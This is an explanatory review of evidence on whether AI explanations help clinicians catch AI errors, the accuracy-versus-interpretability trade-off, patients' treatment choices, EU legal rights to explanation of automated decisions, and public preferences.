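Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with an AI's predictions. For three of the six, the investigators had deliberately biased the AI. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

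Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The changes from that baseline give these figures:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased AI made clinicians much less accurate, and explanations recovered only about two percentage points of the loss. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the explanations may have had no effect. Replacing the biased AI with the standard one raised accuracy by about 14 points, which is a strong argument for finding such biases before release.

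The fault was visible in the explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This didn't help, possibly because clinicians who see a highlighted patch on a chest X-ray can easily assume that the AI has noticed whatever they would have looked for.

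The participants read case descriptions in a survey and might have been more careful with real patients. But experienced radiologists can also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The investigators had made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the AI's credibility, which gave the radiologists a short but misleading testing history of their own.

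### More agreement or better judgement?

Later experiments suggest that explanations often make people more willing to agree with an AI, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

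Greater agreement can still raise average accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time, those figures would mean that people were right in 64% of cases without explanations and 67% with them. Reporting only the average would make the explanations look successful, even though people had become no better at recognising errors. People would have been right in 80% of cases if they had accepted every answer.

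Citations can have a similar effect. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a program that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA's accuracy was about 88% on the 192 questions for which it can be calculated from the published figures, so the physicians probably did somewhat worse with CORA than CORA did alone.

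The physicians also rated whether the sources supported CORA's answer. When their first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases where they thought the sources didn't support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought the sources did. This doesn't prove that the citations misled them, because a physician who was already wavering may have read the sources more favourably. Chanda and colleagues also had no comparison group that saw the answers without citations. The result is still worrying, because people usually recommend citations as a way to check an AI.

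*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) found that about half of physicians trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation methods it compared. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. With the best method, a box around the suspicious area combined with a written report, 32% of the physicians' diagnoses were still false and another 20% were partly false.

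Some results are more favourable to explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those who saw only the AI's output. Experts with explanations were more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones, and Ferrario and Loi's argument depends on this. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, explanations seemed to make clinicians more confident when the AI was right about a genetic syndrome and less confident when it was wrong, but the uncertainty was large.

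Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight sleep specialists mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings. When the specialists did their own scoring first and used the AI only to review it, their median performance at marking individual events was about 30% better with an AI that gave explanations than with one that didn't. The review took extra time, and the sample was very small. The study also measured performance against the clinical standard on which the developers had trained the AI, so specialists who agreed with the AI may have had an advantage. Still, this arrangement is close to the one Ferrario and Loi describe, in which a clinician uses the explanation to check a doubtful result.

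Hatherley and colleagues suggest other ways to discourage automatic agreement, such as making clinicians wait 30 seconds or commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Committing first is not enough by itself, because the physicians who used CORA had recorded their own judgement and still often abandoned it.

### How much the reviews can settle

Counting the studies that report a benefit makes explanations look more useful than examining what those studies compared. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported a benefit. In one of these, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with AI and explanations. Nearly all of that improvement came from the AI's predictions,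 which alone raised accuracy to 87.7%, and the further gain with explanations was not statistically significant.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that explanations protected clinicians, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Both favourable results came from explanations designed to make clinicians think again, such as by presenting arguments for competing answers. In one of the unfavourable studies, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it give the wrong classification. The typical study had about ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated most studies as having a high risk of bias.

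Broader reviews are also inconclusive. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI and the correctness of its advice had the most consistent effects, ahead of explainability. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Good explanations were among the likely reasons, but three of those 11 studies also reported excessive reliance or a similar bias.

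Explanations can therefore make a clinician and an AI more reliable as a pair, but they may not. An explanation is a poor substitute for data on how the pair performs unless that kind of explanation has been tested with clinicians, including on cases where the AI is wrong.

### Could a less accurate system do more good?

Some philosophers defend interpretable AI, meaning systems that people can understand, even when a black box is more accurate. Supporters of the Validation View warn that choosing a less accurate system can lead to more deaths. Those who defend interpretable AI reply that patients benefit from what clinicians do with a result, so a more accurate system may still lead to worse care.

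Clinicians may not use a system they don't understand. People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing that it usually works, especially if they are experts, have watched it make mistakes or find it opaque. Suppose clinicians working alone detect 75% of patients with a disease. A black box would detect 90%, but they consult it for only half their patients. An interpretable system would detect 85%, and they consult it for nine patients in ten. If they accept the system's result whenever they consult it, they detect 82.5% of cases with the black box and 84% with the interpretable system.

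Accuracy may also matter less when the AI has a modest role. In interviews by Carrie Cai and colleagues, some pathologists wanted an AI only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge themselves. For them, understanding why the AI had picked an area could be more useful than a few extra points of accuracy. Developers may not always have to choose between accuracy and readability, since readable models sometimes match black boxes in accuracy, as one did in the pneumonia data.

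The argument is sound in principle, but it depends on explanations making clinicians more willing to accept good advice, and the evidence for that is mixed. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a foetus from ultrasound images. Their model could explain its estimate by showing similar parts of images it had seen in training. The clinicians saw 65 images in each of three stages:

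| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with them. Clinicians moved, on average, 65% of the way towards the model's estimate without explanations and 71% with them, which was also not a clear difference. Their stated trust in the model fell slightly, if it changed at all. Some found the explanations confusing or noticed that the model did not reason as they did. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but Nicolson and colleagues found nothing that predicted who they would be.

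Ud Din and colleagues also describe a system used in a real emergency department, where 45 physicians received its predictions with heat maps. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses, so explanations evidently do not always overcome reluctance.

Neither study compared a black box with a less accurate readable system, so neither refutes the argument. A hospital could run a trial in which clinicians use each system, to find out which helps patients more. If the readable system did, the trial results would be a good reason for patients to prefer it.

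### When no clinician is involved

An autonomous system such as IDx-DR has no clinician to catch its errors. Most patients could not judge an explanation, so giving them one would not make the results more reliable.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications and finds no consensus on whether medical AI has to be explainable. Blackman and Veerapen see compelling arguments against autonomous black boxes, but complain that many authors confuse a lack of explanation with a lack of human involvement. The two are separate, since a hospital can have a doctor review a black box's output or let a fully readable program act without review.

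Removing the clinician can improve accuracy. In the ultrasound experiment, the model made smaller errors alone than clinicians made with its help, although the clinicians had not trained to estimate age by eye. A person might still notice something outside the model's task, such as a photograph of the wrong patient. A clinic can keep part of this benefit by sending doubtful cases to a specialist. An explanation might help the specialist with those cases, but it does not help patients whose results the system issues alone.

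### Choosing a treatment

Patients may want an explanation even when the result is certainly right, because knowing a diagnosis doesn't settle what to do about it. In shared decision-making, the clinician and the patient discuss the evidence, the options and what matters to the patient, and decide together. One argument for explanations is that shared decision-making is impossible if neither of them knows why an AI recommends a treatment.

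The philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch give the example of a woman with breast cancer. An opaque AI ranks removing both breasts as her best treatment and lists the side effects. She asks her doctor why this would be better than a smaller operation. The doctor can tell her that the AI has been right about most patients, but not why it ranks this operation first for her. Those who use the example to defend explanations accept that a good test record may justify the doctor in believing the AI, but argue that it doesn't give the doctor enough to discuss such a drastic choice with her.

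Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors need to explain, rather than the algorithm, the treatments and what they would mean for the patient. In their view, patients lose autonomy when a system offers only one option or ranks options by a goal the patient doesn't share. A program that ranks treatments by how long patients live may put the wrong treatment first for somebody who mainly wants to avoid suffering. Durán and Jongsma want such systems to present several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects from the system or the physician. The patient can then choose by their own values, even if nobody can follow the system's calculation.

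This reply works if the numbers for each option are reliable. Suppose the woman learns that her risk of another breast cancer within ten years is 4% if surgeons remove both breasts and 9% after a smaller operation with radiotherapy. If she trusts these figures, she can decide whether a five-percentage-point reduction is worth the larger operation. Knowing which connections in a neural network produced the figures would not help her. She needs to know what they measure, though, because a lower risk of another cancer may not mean a longer life.

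The numbers are harder to obtain than Durán and Jongsma's reply suggests. Accurate predictions of how patients do under the usual care don't show how they would do under a different treatment, as in the case of the pneumonia patients with asthma. Good evidence on the choice between operations usually comes from trials that compare them. If the AI's ranking isn't based on such evidence, the woman should doubt it, and an explanation of how the AI arrived at the ranking would not supply that evidence.

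Blackman and Veerapen add that informed consent has never required doctors to know the mechanism behind everything they recommend. Doctors treat idiopathic diseases, whose cause nobody knows, and they reach some diagnoses only by ruling out the alternatives. They also argue that a doctor who has other reasons for recommending the treatment can explain those, while a doctor who has none could not judge the AI's explanation and would have to rely on the AI's test record anyway.

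The second half of this dilemma goes too far, because a doctor who couldn't have chosen the operation alone may still recognise a bad reason for it. If the explanation shows that the AI gave great weight to a family history of breast cancer, and the woman has none, the doctor will see that the recommendation is based on a false record. The doctor can correct this mistake without understanding the rest of the model.

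Explanations can also be valuable for a reason that has little to do with reliability. Blackman and Veerapen quote some writers who argue that patients can find it easier to accept an upsetting diagnosis, and keep some sense of dignity, if a doctor can tell them how it was reached. That is a good reason for doctors to explain what they can. It might justify accepting a slightly less accurate system for some decisions, but it doesn't make the diagnosis more likely to be true.

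### Contesting a decision

An explanation can help a person show that a decision about them was wrong. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this requires in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found the customer's credit standing too low.

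The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. It could be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result, but a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

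A hospital could apply the same idea to a program that decides how soon patients have surgery. The hospital might tell a patient that the program would have classed the case as urgent if the records had shown recent weight loss. A patient who has lost weight would then know that the records are incomplete. The hospital can produce this explanation by running the program again with one entry changed, without knowing how the program works internally.

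An explanation can help people contest mistakes even when a system is autonomous and well tested. NarxCare flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Hearing that the program was usually right would have done little for her, but if she had known which prescriptions it had counted, she could have pointed out the mistake. An explanation is less useful when the input is a retinal photograph, since the patient can't find errors in it. The practical way to contest that result is to have another examination.

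The GDPR right mainly covers decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023, the same court held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, the right might cover a diagnostic result that doctors almost always follow, but probably not one that a doctor seriously weighs against other evidence. Both cases concerned credit, so their effect on medicine is uncertain. When the right applies, it entitles the patient to information about the decision, but not to see the system's sensitivity or calibration.

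Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right to an explanation of some decisions that people make with the help of AI. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation that used the AI for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

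Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems on a list in the act. The list includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, decide who is eligible for public healthcare, or set the price of health insurance. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device rather than because it is on the list, so Article 86 does not cover it. A European patient with a negative result from a retinal system could not use Article 86 to demand an explanation.

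Under the EU AI Act as passed in 2024, the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's proposed postponement of November 2025 would keep that date but delay the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 at the latest. It is therefore doubtful how much people could do with the right before then.

A right to contest a decision is also different from a right to an explanation. Some writers covered in Blackman and Veerapen's review argue that fairness requires good reasons for a decision and a real opportunity to challenge it, and that institutions can provide both without an explainable tool. A quick second examination often helps a patient more than a page about the program. But it is not enough when a hospital must allocate something scarce, such as donor kidneys, because patients who have to wait can fairly ask what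 rule put others ahead of them.

### What people prefer

Several studies have asked the public to choose between accuracy and explanation. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) held two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, each with 18 members who spent five days hearing and discussing evidence. The jurors compared three AI systems, and the more accurate systems were harder to explain. For medical uses, such as diagnosing a stroke, they favoured accuracy. For uses such as shortlisting job applicants, they thought explanation was at least as important. One reason was that rejected applicants, unlike stroke patients, could use an explanation to improve their chances next time.

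Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found in seven studies with 2,475 participants that people liked AI to be interpretable, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But under those same conditions, people put accuracy first if they couldn't have both.

Patients seem less willing to give up explanations when the loss of accuracy is small. Felix Busch and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 14,000 hospital patients in 43 countries. About 70% preferred explainable AI and about 73% preferred decisions led by a physician, even if this made the results slightly less accurate. In a Danish survey by Thomas Ploug and colleagues (2021), explainability also affected people's choices, but less than whether a physician had final responsibility.

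These results are compatible, because people may take "slightly less accurate" to mean a difference that hardly matters. A patient who accepts a slight loss of accuracy might refuse if told how many more cases the explainable system would miss. The jurors also had five days to think about the trade-off, while most survey respondents had a few minutes.

Hospitals have good reason to take these preferences seriously, since patients who dislike a system may avoid screening. But wanting an explanation is different from having a reason to trust the system that gives it. Hatherley and colleagues mention an experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no real information produced about as much trust as genuine ones. A hospital could please many patients with such explanations without making any diagnosis more reliable. If it offers a less accurate system because patients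 prefer explanations, it should at least tell them how many more errors to expect.
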